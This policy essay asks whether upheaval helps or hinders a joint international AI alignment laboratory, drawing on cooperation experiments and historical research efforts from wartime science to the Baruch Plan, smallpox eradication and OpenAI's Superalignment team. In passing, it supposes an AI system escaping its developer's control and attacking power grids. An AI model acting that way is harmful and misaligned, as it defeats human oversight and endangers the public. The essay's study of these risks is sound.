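Players in Milinski's game knew that €120 would save them. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes experiments in which some groups lacked this kind of information. Groups mostly avoided disaster when they knew the danger point, even if they did not know how much damage crossing it would do. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the danger point was.

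Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, measured how much uncertainty about a tipping point it takes to undermine cooperation. They report results for 500 students at a German university, in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, the first ten costing 10 cents each and the rest €1 each. Each chip contributed paid every member of the group 5 cents. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15. In the simplest version, everybody knew that the group needed 150 chips. In the others, a computer chose the number at random from a range after the students had contributed.

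A student who buys one more €1 chip gets 5 cents back, so the chip costs 95 cents. If the others are all doing their part and the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere between 145 and 155 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. With €15 at stake, that is worth €1.50, so the chip is worth buying. If the range is 140 to 160, the chip lowers the chance by only 5 percentage points, which is worth 75 cents, and the student does better to keep the money. The chip's cost and benefit are equal when the range is about 15.8 chips wide (15 ÷ 0.95).

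The students behaved much as this calculation predicts:

| Chips needed | Protection one more chip buys its owner | Groups that avoided disaster | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Not applicable | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
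| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None for certain; 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

In every version, the group as a whole would have gained by buying enough chips to be safe. With a range of 140 to 160, an extra chip cost one member €1 and gained the group about €8, because it protected all ten members. Yet cooperation went from fairly successful to hopeless when the range doubled from 10 chips to 20.

Promises also became less reliable when the danger point was uncertain. Before contributing, the students made nonbinding pledges about how much they would give. Those who knew the danger point mostly used their pledges to say what they would do. Those who knew only that it lay within a wide range mostly used them to encourage others to contribute. Similar students were less trustworthy in the uncertain version, so a history of broken promises may reflect the situation more than anyone's character.

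The threat of a disaster can increase cooperation even when people don't know exactly at what point it would begin. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) summarises experiments in which people contributed more to avoid a disaster that might begin anywhere in a range than to prevent gradual damage with no disaster. Their contributions were often still too small to avoid the disaster.

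### AI as a shared threat and as a rival threat

An AI system that escaped its developer's control and attacked power grids around the world would be a shared threat. One that obeyed China's government would be a threat from a rival to the United States, as one that obeyed the US government would be to China. The same system can be both kinds of threat, because an American official may not know whether a powerful Chinese system is more likely to escape or to obey Beijing.

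Fear of losing control of AI gives rivals a reason to do alignment research together, but partial success, as in Hobbhahn's scenario, makes each side's AI a more reliable weapon, which gives them a reason to stop sharing. The imagined laboratory would probably benefit from a threat from a rival, at least at first, if its members were all allies, but it would be in serious trouble if they included both the United States and China.

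A shared threat leads people to cooperate only on the problem it creates. The boys at Robbers Cave repaired the water supply because they were thirsty, and the students bought chips because the chips prevented the loss. But an alignment laboratory would not stop a bank run or find work for people whom AI had replaced. A financial crisis might therefore bring finance ministers together, and the laboratory could still lose its budget. Upheaval is most likely to help when an AI system that nobody can control has clearly caused it, because the laboratory's research would then address what people fear.

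Sherif's joint tasks also involved problems that neither group could solve alone. Alignment research fits this description less well than adopting safety methods or pausing does, because a well-funded company could respond to a frightening incident by spending more on its own safety team. A shared danger should therefore give companies a stronger reason to agree on standards or a pause than to pool their researchers.

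A pause, however, depends on knowing where the danger begins. Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it can escape human control, so developers are more like the students who faced a wide range than those who knew they needed 150 chips. Each developer can tell itself that one more model is probably safe. Better tests of dangerous abilities would narrow the range, but the students' results suggest that a modest improvement might change very little until the range was narrow enough to make caution worthwhile.

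The same calculation gives a reason for hope, because cooperation can tolerate a wider range when the potential loss is larger. If each student had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would have been about 158 chips, and in theory even the range from 100 to 200 would have allowed cooperation. Human extinction would be an enormous loss, so governments that took it seriously should be willing to pay for safety despite great uncertainty, but they would first have to believe it could happen.

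Suppose a government values avoiding a catastrophe at $10 trillion, and its leaders are deciding whether to contribute $10 billion to the laboratory. If they think the money would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, it is worth $5 billion to them, so they refuse. If a well-documented incident convinces them that the research would lower the chance by 0.2 percentage points, it is worth $20 billion, so they pay. An incident that frightened them but gave no evidence about whether the research would help might not change their decision.

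Trust might be easier to build through several small projects than through one large agreement. The Eagles and Rattlers went back to fighting after their first joint task, and a single emergency meeting between rival governments could improve relations just as briefly. The governments could begin by testing one another's models for a particular fault, then share the cost of a larger experiment. Building trust this way takes time, which a fast takeoff might not allow.

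### From students and villagers to governments and companies

The players in Barclay and Benard's game earned about 22 Canadian dollars each, and none of them could lose an election or go bankrupt. They chose anonymously and could not speak to each other. Barclay and Benard argue that the direction of their results should hold wherever people face similar incentives, but that the size of the effects will vary. That seems reasonable, so we can't use the 7 percentage points to predict how much a government would spend.

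Some evidence links behaviour in games to cooperation outside them. Bauer and colleagues describe research in Ethiopia, where communities with more members who cooperated in games also formed more effective groups to manage their forests. But those groups were made up of neighbours. A trade ministry and an AI company are very different from a village, and the war studies show that whom people count as part of their own group can matter a great deal.

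Unlike the students, governments can write treaties, inspect each other's facilities and punish those who stay out. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this kind of enforcement when fear of an uncertain danger point is too weak to deter cheating, and cite the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty. Hurlstone, a psychologist who reviewed the climate experiments in 2017, also lists the prospect of reward or punishment through reputation among the influences on whether groups succeed. Companies and governments have more reputation to lose than anonymous students.

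On the other hand, the students all accepted the same rules, and a computer told them when they had failed. Governments might argue for months about whether an AI system had escaped control or somebody had told it to attack. Leaders also need support at home. Sherif observed that leaders who negotiate with another group will lose their followers if they are too far out of step with their own. A president who privately saw AI as a shared danger might therefore be unable to fund a laboratory with China if voters saw China itself as the threat.

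## When has upheaval broken up large research efforts?

Experiments leave out most of what a big project could lose in a crisis, such as its budget, its best staff and the politicians who defend it. In several historical cases, upheaval struck while scientists, governments or a company were attempting something large. It usually did some damage, but it was rarely the only cause of failure, and in one case the trouble started partly because a threat had gone away.

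### German scientists after the First World War

Science was unusually international before 1914. The leading scientific nations had founded an International Association of Academies, and Britain's Royal Society coordinated a catalogue of almost every scientific paper in the world. Its publication stopped when war broke out. Scientists on both sides went to work on poison gas, and 93 German intellectuals signed a manifesto that defended their army's conduct in Belgium and denied that it had wrongfully killed civilians there. After the war, Allied scientists set up an International Research Council that shut out Germany and its former allies until 1926.

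*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures how much the break in scientific cooperation during and after the First World War delayed journals, using the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on each one as it arrived. Before the war, a German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach the library. It took about 500 days in 1917 and still took about 100 in 1923. There were 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. In 1919 the organisers of every international conference barred German scientists, and about half still did in 1925. Albert Einstein was the only German invited to the 1924 Solvay physics conference, and he declined because his German colleagues had not been invited.

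Scientists on opposing sides lost track of one another's new work. In 160 leading journals, the share of references to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent relative to research from home. References to the enemy's prewar research did not fall similarly, which suggests that most scientists were willing to cite the other side but had not seen its new papers.

They also produced less. Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on the best research from the enemy camp with fields that had relied on the best research from home. After 1914, American biochemists' publications fell by about 30 percent relative to those of American biologists, who had depended less on foreign work. The loss was at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 percent.

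War disrupts science in many other ways, so the researchers tested several rival explanations. They found no sign in more than 6,500 obituaries that the scientists who depended on foreign research had died in unusual numbers. The result also held when they excluded the chemists, who did most of the weapons work. But the 30 percent figure comes from comparing fields, so it would overstate the total loss if money or talent moved from biochemistry into biology.

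These scientists had no joint budget, so their experience is most relevant to the hope that one group will solve alignment and publish the answer for everyone. Journals no longer travel by ship, so a war today would be less likely to delay a paper, but a government that treated alignment research as a military secret could stop researchers from publishing at all. The boycott also lasted more than seven years after the fighting ended, longer than a five-year laboratory would exist.

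### The Baruch Plan

After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed putting atomic energy under international control. A group of American experts, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, produced the most detailed proposal in March 1946. Under their plan, a United Nations authority would own all the raw material for bombs, operate every dangerous atomic facility and run large research centres of its own. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would end up with most of them if the arrangement collapsed.

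Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, made it tougher. His version threatened violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no country could veto. It would also begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet Union replied by proposing a treaty that required the destruction of all atomic weapons within three months. In December, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

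Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed:

- Stalin was fully committed to building a Soviet bomb.
- Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans could also have shown them which Soviet plants to attack.
- Most American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, so they were not very worried about an arms race. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.
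- Disputes over Poland, Germany and Iran had made each side trust the other less.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan.

Upheaval helps to explain why anyone took such a radical plan seriously. A terrible war had just ended, a single bomb could now destroy a city, and many people felt that ordinary politics had failed. The plan then failed because of distrust, but much of that distrust came from conflicting interests in Europe and Asia, so the two governments might well have failed to agree even in a calmer decade.

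The plan is also better evidence about pacing than about joint research, because states would have had to give up their own dangerous work. An American proposal from November 1945 started with an easier step, a UN agency that would spread scientific information and give researchers free access to basic science. Even this step was difficult, because Stalin saw scientific exchange as a way to extract knowledge from the Americans, and some Americans feared the same thing. Rival governments could be equally suspicious of a joint alignment laboratory if its findings also helped to make AI more capable.

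Some of the ideas behind the plan outlived it. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs, credits the plan with influencing nuclear safeguards, the checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

### Soviet science after 1991

The Soviet Union had one of the largest scientific establishments in the world, and in the late 1980s the central government paid for about 97 percent of it. That government ceased to exist in December 1991. Dezhina and Graham (2002), in *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support*, give figures for what happened next in Russia:

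| Year | Civilian science as a share of national output | Civilian science as a share of the federal budget | Research staff compared with 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1.03% | 7.43% | 86.3% |
| 1992 | 0.54% | 2.62% | 78.9% |
| 1995 | 0.36% | 1.99% | 54.6% |
| 1998 | 0.28% | 1.58% | 44.0% |
| 1999 | 0.32% | 2.15% | 44.9% |

Funding fell much faster than the number of people working in science. Spending on science almost halved as a share of national output in one year, while output itself was shrinking. Over the decade, federal spending on civilian science fell to about a fifth of its 1990 level. Scientists protested, but the government was more afraid of striking miners and discontented soldiers.

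Estimates of how many researchers emigrated from Russia between 1993 and 1996 run from about 7,000 to as many as 40,000. The science ministry counted about 2,000 permanent departures a year, or 8,000 over those four years, but this leaves out people who worked abroad on contracts. Far more researchers stayed in Russia but moved to other kinds of work, by one estimate ten for each one who emigrated.

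Some of the decline was deliberate. About three-quarters of Soviet research resources had gone to the military, and the new government wanted to spend less on weapons. Dezhina and Graham add that the old system produced little for its size. But the cuts also damaged mathematics and theoretical physics, where Soviet scientists had been among the best in the world.

An emergency grant programme provides good evidence that lack of money was driving people out of research. In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million to scientists in the former Soviet Union. His foundation first paid $500, about a year's salary, to basic researchers who had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988. It made these payments within four months of announcing the programme.

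In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2011) compared scientists who only just qualified for grants with others who only just missed out. For example, a physicist who had published the first of three papers in 1988 could get a grant, but one with an almost identical record who had published the first in 1987 could not. In the final version of the study, Ganguli (2017) found that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cut-off, persuaded many to stay in science and had lasting effects.

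More than 28,000 scientists received the $500, so the payments cost a little over $14 million. The payments were most effective at keeping people in research outside Moscow, where jobs were scarcer. A second grant, for the teams of leading scientists, raised the leaders' output but also seems to have made it easier for them to emigrate. The doubling applies only to people who had barely qualified, so another $14 million would not necessarily have doubled the output of Soviet science.

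A reserve fund could protect salaries at a joint alignment laboratory in much the same way, but paying for experiments would be harder. Russian institutes practically stopped buying equipment so that they could pay their staff. Alignment researchers with salaries but no computing power would soon run out of useful work.

The collapse also made Soviet science more international. Ganguli (2014) describes how researchers who had been fairly isolated from the West could now travel, emigrate and talk to foreign colleagues. A former director of Russia's main research foundation estimated that foreign sources paid for about half of the country's basic science in 1995. Foreign funders helped partly because they feared that weapons scientists would sell their knowledge to hostile states or terrorists.

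Other countries did not necessarily gain what Russia lost. Borjas and Doran, in *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science*, found little evidence that Soviet scientists who moved to the United States made the scientists already there more productive.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

The end of the Soviet Union also removed a rival that had helped justify American spending on science. In October 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a machine for smashing protons together in an 87-kilometre tunnel in Texas. The government had already spent about $2 billion on it.

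Historians and physicists disagree about how much the end of the Cold War contributed to the cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider. Riordan (2000), in *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider*, paid it special attention. A Physics World review of a later book that Riordan co-wrote puts it first among five main causes. According to the American Physical Society, Congress lost interest in funding basic research as a form of international competition.

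But Riordan (2016) concluded that the project was too large and expensive for one country. The collider's direct competitor had always been Europe, not the Soviet Union. The Reagan administration had started the project to restore American leadership in particle physics, which made it hard to ask other countries for money later.

The supercollider's cost had also grown from a little over $5 billion to nearly $11 billion, according to figures from Riordan and the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* lists more than $1 billion in detectors, land and other items missing from the estimates. The rising cost made the project an easy target for members of Congress who wanted to cut the deficit.

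A large project can survive a cost overrun. The European laboratory CERN was designing its own machine, the Large Hadron Collider. The cost rose from 2.8 billion to more than 4.3 billion Swiss francs, but CERN finished the machine and used it to discover the Higgs boson. More than 20 countries had committed money or equipment, and a council of member governments settled disputes in private. The American project, by contrast, had to win a new vote in Congress every year. The comparison is imperfect because CERN's overrun was about 54 percent, while the American estimate roughly doubled.

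The end of the Cold War hurt the American collider in two less obvious ways. Engineers who had lost work in the shrinking defence industry joined the project, and their methods clashed with the physicists'. In 1993, officials also drafted a letter from President Clinton asking Japan for $1 billion. White House advisers objected, partly because the request might suggest that the collider mattered more than Japanese aid to Russia, and Clinton never sent the letter. Aid to Russia thus competed with the collider for Japanese money, even though the United States was not going through a comparable upheaval.

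The case is evidence against the claim that upheaval is what endangers large research projects. The world had become safer for Americans, so a project that depended partly on rivalry became harder to defend. A joint alignment laboratory could suffer similarly if several quiet years persuaded governments that AI was not very dangerous.

### CERN and Russia

CERN had cooperated with Soviet scientists since the 1960s, through much of the Cold War, and Russia later helped to build the Large Hadron Collider. According to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024), CERN suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. That June, CERN's council agreed to end cooperation with Russia and its ally Belarus.

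CERN took much longer to end its agreement with Russia, letting it expire only on 30 November 2024, 33 months after the invasion of Ukraine. CERN's agreements usually last five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice (CERN, 2023). The Moscow Times' *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted* (2024) reported that the decision would affect about 500 scientists linked to Russian institutes. CERN still works with Russian scientists employed elsewhere, and made an exception for one nuclear-physics laboratory.

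The council cited the invasion, so there is little doubt about the cause. CERN's governments no longer wanted to work with the Russian state, although they had not run out of money and the two sides could still have done physics together. CERN lost a partner because of the war, but the collider kept running and the research continued.

ITER, the fusion reactor in France, made the opposite choice. *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (Euronews, September 2026) reported that Russia still had a role in the project despite European sanctions. One likely reason is that ITER's members contribute mostly by building parts of the reactor, so if one left, the reactor would be missing parts. A joint alignment laboratory might be harder to break up if each member supplied something the others could not easily replace, though it would also suffer more if a member left anyway.

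### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Upheaval can also start inside a company. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team, and the company made its 20 percent computing pledge to support it.

On 17 November the company's board, including Sutskever, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Sutskever, who had publicly regretted the decision by then, lost his seat on the board. The team carried on for a while, and in December it published research on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one and announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers.

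Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to the promised 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI had not said publicly how it would measure the 20 percent, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping its promise.

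The crisis probably hurt the team by weakening Sutskever, its most senior defender. But OpenAI was also short of chips for its fast-growing business, so the team might not have got the chips it needed even if the board had never dismissed Altman.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it left out any computing power that OpenAI secured after July 2023. If the company's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 percent of the new total.

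OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups, made co-founder John Schulman head of alignment work, and created a safety and security committee on its board. But Schulman left for Anthropic that August, and in October OpenAI closed another team, which had advised on preparing for highly capable AI. Leike had already joined Anthropic to lead similar alignment research, and Sutskever had founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. The work therefore continued in several places, though OpenAI's original four-year plan lasted less than a year.

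### Money, trust, people and sponsors

The six efforts lost different things:

| Effort | What struck | Main losses | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| International science after 1914 | A world war | Trust between scientists | Separate research in each camp |
| Baruch Plan | The atomic bomb and growing rivalry | Trust between governments | Ideas about nuclear safeguards |
| Soviet science | The collapse of the state | Money, then people | A smaller system with foreign support |
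| Super Collider | The end of the Cold War and budget cuts | Political sponsors, then money | CERN's smaller collider |
| CERN's work with Russia | The war in Ukraine | Political trust | The collider and its other partners |
| Superalignment team | A boardroom crisis | A sponsor, then people | Similar research at other companies |

Scientists are harder to replace than funding. Funding can disappear within a year, but a donor can replace some of it almost as quickly, as Soros did. Few of the Russian scientists who had gone abroad ever returned, and some who did took up management or programming instead of basic research.

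Trust can take longest to recover, and extra money may not help. A grant would not have got German physicists into a conference whose organisers had barred them. This is probably the most worrying pattern in the six cases for a laboratory that included both the United States and China, because a serious quarrel could outlast the need for the research.

A political sponsor can be important without contributing money or research. The House of Representatives backed the Super Collider by 331 votes to 92 in 1989, but Congress cancelled it four years later. A project is safer when no single supporter can end it, which is one reason the Large Hadron Collider benefited from having a council and many foreign partners.

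### How often large projects fail anyway

We chose all six cases because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often upheaval breaks up research. Large projects also fail in calm times. Suppose 20 percent fail in ordinary conditions and 30 percent fail during upheaval. Two-thirds of the failures during upheaval would then have happened anyway, but historians could attribute every one of them to a war or crisis.

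The best-known figures on large projects come from the 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, in which Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report on a database of more than 16,000 projects, such as railways, dams and computer systems. Only 8.5 percent met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5 percent also delivered the benefits their planners had promised. By that standard the Large Hadron Collider counts as a failure, because it was late and over budget. These figures are discouraging, but they do not measure how many projects lost their funding or their partners, and few of the projects were joint research efforts between rivals.

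An overrun on its own seems to be weak evidence that upheaval harmed a project. Discussing the Super Collider, a physicist quoted by APS pointed out that other large physics projects had doubled in cost during their design and still received enough money to finish.

A fairer test would start with every project of a certain kind that was under way when a crisis began. For example, one could list all the large projects that had Russian partners in February 2022 and count how many still had them three years later, then do the same for projects whose partners were at peace. The first list would include both CERN, which ended its cooperation with Russia, and ITER, which kept Russia as a member.

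## When has danger produced large joint research efforts?

Danger has also started large research efforts and rescued failing ones. In the five cases below, governments or companies responded to a war, an economic collapse, a disease or an accident by organising joint work. These cases count against the claim that upheaval makes cooperation harder. But only one brought rival governments together, and in most the danger did not damage the institutions that paid for the work.

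### American science in the Second World War

In June 1940, a year and a half before the United States entered the war, the engineer Vannevar Bush proposed to President Roosevelt that civilian scientists work on military problems. Roosevelt approved the proposal, and the resulting committee grew into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that OSRD spent over $536 million (over $9 billion in 2022 dollars) on more than 2,500 contracts. That was between ten and a hundred times what the US government had previously invested in research.

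People who want a model for urgent research usually choose the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects*, argue that the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) is a better model for some problems because it worked on many at once. OSRD also did the early work on the bomb, spending $19 million on atomic fission and pursuing five ways of making bomb material because nobody knew which would succeed. The army took over in May 1943, once scientists understood the physics, and the first test followed in July 1945.

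OSRD could start quickly because it removed several ordinary obstacles:

- In the summer of 1940, its staff surveyed universities to find out which researchers and equipment they had.
- Officials could review a project within a week, and researchers usually began work weeks or months before anyone signed a contract.
- Some companies refused to take part while the government alone decided who would own their inventions. Officials then gave many companies the first right to patent, and kept free use for defence.
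- Drug companies working on penicillin received antitrust waivers, so they could share information without breaking competition law.

Fear of war had already brought 78 percent of the country's leading physicists into the research by October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor.

The development of penicillin shows that danger and upheaval can affect research differently. A laboratory at Oxford purified the drug in 1939, but could not make enough to test on people or persuade drug companies in war-torn Britain to do so. In 1941 one of its leaders, Howard Florey, went to the United States for help. American companies were making 425 million units a month by December 1943 and nearly 650 billion by June 1945. The war slowed work on penicillin in Britain, which was being bombed, but sped it up in the United States, where factories were safe. A crisis might similarly help a joint alignment laboratory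 if it happened abroad but hurt it if it happened at home.

Britain and the United States were allies, so we can learn little from OSRD about cooperation between rivals. *America, Jump-started*, another study of OSRD's contracts, finds that the spending created clusters of technology companies that lasted until at least the 1970s. Gross and Sampat caution that some accounts of how OSRD worked come from people who helped run it and had their own policies to promote.

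### An emergency fund for German science

German scientists faced upheaval at home after the First World War. Research budgets were no higher than in 1913, although salaries had risen and the currency had lost much of its value. The German Research Foundation's *The origins of the Notgemeinschaft* describes how academics responded in 1920 by founding an Emergency Association to prevent "the complete collapse" of German research.

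The government gave 20 million marks. DFG's *The Reichstag and the Notgemeinschaft in the Founding Years of the 1920s* quotes the interior minister, Erich Koch, who hoped this one-off grant would become permanent. It also quotes a complaint made in parliament in January 1921 that the state had about 1.5 billion marks for policing but was sending scientists out with a begging bowl.

The association survived the hyperinflation of 1923, which made a grant of that size worthless. Its head, Friedrich Schmidt-Ott, came to believe it needed major projects that served "a national need". It brought together researchers from different places to work on metals, geophysics, medicine and nutrition, and in May 1925 it persuaded parliament to give it extra money, according to DFG's *From “crisis management” in research policy to priority setting*. The timing suggests that the association could keep research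 going during the worst of the upheaval, but that money for ambitious joint projects was easier to get once the currency was stable.

Serving a national need later had terrible consequences. *The German Research Foundation 1920–1970*, a scholarly history, describes an organisation that for decades saw its role as promoting patriotic science. After 1933 its leaders followed the priorities of Hitler's government, and it ended up funding "research in support of genocide and expulsion", according to Research Professional News' *History of Germany’s biggest funder lays bare activities during Third Reich*. The organisation survived two upheavals, but by the second its work was no longer worth protecting.

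### Smallpox and the Cold War

The campaign against smallpox is the only one of the five cases that united rival governments. In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate the disease and offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year. The United States was already paying for a WHO campaign against malaria and showed little interest. Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* recounts that for several years the smallpox programme had five staff and a budget of $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

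Smallpox was still killing about two million people a year and a working vaccine existed, but that was not enough to make the superpowers cooperate. American policy changed in 1965, partly because the malaria campaign was failing and partly because the Vietnam War was damaging the country's reputation in the developing world. President Johnson wanted a cheap and uncontroversial way to show that the United States still believed in international cooperation. The war therefore helped the smallpox project, although it did not make the disease more frightening.

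The WHO began a properly funded campaign against smallpox in 1967 and recorded the last case ten years later. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from a Washington think tank, puts total contributions at $64 million, including $28 million that 40 countries besides the two superpowers gave. The United States spent $32 million, roughly what it had been paying every two years to control the disease at home. The Soviet Union supplied 1.4 billion doses of vaccine between 1958 and 1979.

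CSIS credits the success of smallpox eradication to the WHO's role as a go-between, to each superpower's own reasons for taking part, and to politicians who mostly left the health experts alone. Donald Henderson, the American who ran the programme, dealt privately with faulty batches of Soviet vaccine to avoid embarrassing his partners. The work continued through wars in Nigeria, Bangladesh and the Horn of Africa.

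The smallpox eradication campaign mainly applied an existing discovery, since Edward Jenner had developed the first smallpox vaccine in 1796. It is therefore better evidence that rivals can adopt a safety method together than that they can search for one together. Its success is also unusual, because the other six attempts to eradicate a human disease have failed or are unfinished.

Cooperation on vaccines also did not stop the two sides from preparing to fight. In 1992 a senior figure from the Soviet weapons programme revealed that the Soviet Union had secretly developed a highly lethal strain of smallpox during the Cold War, according to the history website Not Even Past. A government could likewise contribute honestly to a joint alignment laboratory while secretly using what it learned to build AI weapons.

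### Nuclear companies after Three Mile Island

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. By December, US nuclear companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. In 2010 INPO had 26 member companies with 104 reactors and a budget of $99 million. Each company paid according to how many reactors it owned, an average of about $950,000 per reactor.

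INPO inspects each site every two years. A team of about 20 people, some on loan from other companies, studies the site's data for two weeks and then spends two weeks there. INPO grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president reads out all the grades to the companies' chief executives in private, and anyone responsible for a 4 has to explain it on the spot. The companies' shared insurer charges less for sites with good grades, and would soon discuss withdrawing cover from a company that left INPO. According to a document on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, every company with authority to run a US nuclear plant has remained a member throughout.

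The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*, explains the companies' motive. The book, based on more than a hundred interviews, describes an industry in which one company's accident could ruin all the others. Because the danger came from inside the group, members had a reason to help their weakest competitor instead of enjoying its troubles.

Peer pressure was not enough on its own, however. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant, including employees sleeping on the job. Letters and further inspections did not fix the problems. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down, and a panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for reopening it. Several top executives lost their jobs. The oil spill commission concluded that industries can add to government oversight but cannot replace it. It contrasted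 INPO with a voluntary programme from 2004 that let the largest US investment banks assess their own risks. The financial regulator called that programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns badly misjudged the housing market.

The blogger Jack Devanney gives the regulator much less credit and argues that the companies acted because a nuclear liability law had in effect made them one another's insurers. On either account, the companies' cooperation had legal backing. A group of AI companies with neither a regulator nor shared liability would be a weaker arrangement than INPO, even if its members were equally sincere.

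The commission found that nuclear plants have become more efficient and have fewer emergency shutdowns, though it is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether an inspector funded by the industry can be impartial. AI companies would also have more secrets to protect than nuclear plants, which use fairly similar technology. An official who regulated offshore drilling warned that oil companies might not let rivals' inspectors see confidential equipment.

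### Operation Warp Speed

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 to speed up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. By the end of the year it had committed about $13 billion, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The programme backed six vaccines that worked in different ways, and companies began large-scale manufacturing before their trials finished. The first Americans outside a trial received a vaccine on 14 December, after faster development than for any previous disease.

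This happened during economic disruption. US unemployment was 6.3 percent in January 2021, well below its April 2020 peak but nearly twice the rate before the pandemic. The disruption also slowed the work. One vaccine factory waited four to twelve weeks for supplies that had previously been available within a week. By the end of January, companies had released 63.7 million of the 300 million doses the programme aimed to produce. Even so, government money and a willingness to take financial risks saved far more time than the disruption added.

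Gross and Sampat think America's political divisions may have made it harder to organise research on COVID-19. They also argue that the government focused too much on vaccines and could have used a single body to coordinate work on treatments, testing and hospital care.

Warp Speed needed little of the cooperation that the imagined laboratory would require. One government could afford the whole programme, and the companies did not have to trust each other because each worked on its own vaccine. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a government paying six separate groups to work on alignment in the hope that one succeeded. Such a programme would survive a quarrel between the groups, though upheaval could still stop it.

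### Known science and clear tests

The successful projects mostly started from discoveries that scientists had already made:

| Effort | Who paid | What people already knew | How they could tell whether it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRD | The US government | How radio waves behave, how atoms split and that penicillin kills bacteria | Weapons worked and patients recovered |
| German emergency fund | The German government, with appeals to donors | It varied, because the fund supported many fields | No single test |
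| Smallpox eradication | Two superpowers and 40 other countries | A vaccine that worked | Nobody caught smallpox |
| INPO | The nuclear companies | How to run a reactor well | Inspections and emergency shutdowns |
| Operation Warp Speed | The US government | How similar vaccines had performed | Fewer vaccinated people fell ill |

James Conant, a senior OSRD official, thought that the time for basic research was before a crisis. OSRD's record supports this view. Companies learned to produce natural penicillin, a known substance, in bulk. A parallel project tried to make penicillin artificially, which required chemists to work out its structure first. Some promised results in months, but the project had not succeeded when OSRD shut it down. The search for a malaria drug was similar. Researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds, but the best new one, chloroquine, came too late for the war.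 The army relied on atabrine, which had been on sale before the war.

Aligning AI that is more capable than people looks more like making artificial penicillin than producing the natural kind. Nobody has a method that is known to work and only needs more money. A frightened government could therefore spend billions on alignment during an 18-month takeoff and still not solve it. The atomic bomb is a partial exception, since scientists had to solve many new problems to build it. But they already knew that atoms could split, and they still needed almost five years from the first OSRD contracts to the first test.

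People could also judge the results of these projects more easily than they can judge the results of alignment research. If 100 of the 20,000 unvaccinated people in a vaccine trial fall ill, and five of the 20,000 vaccinated people do, the vaccine has prevented 95 percent of cases. The first two Warp Speed vaccines were about this effective. A politician who distrusted the manufacturer could still check the numbers.

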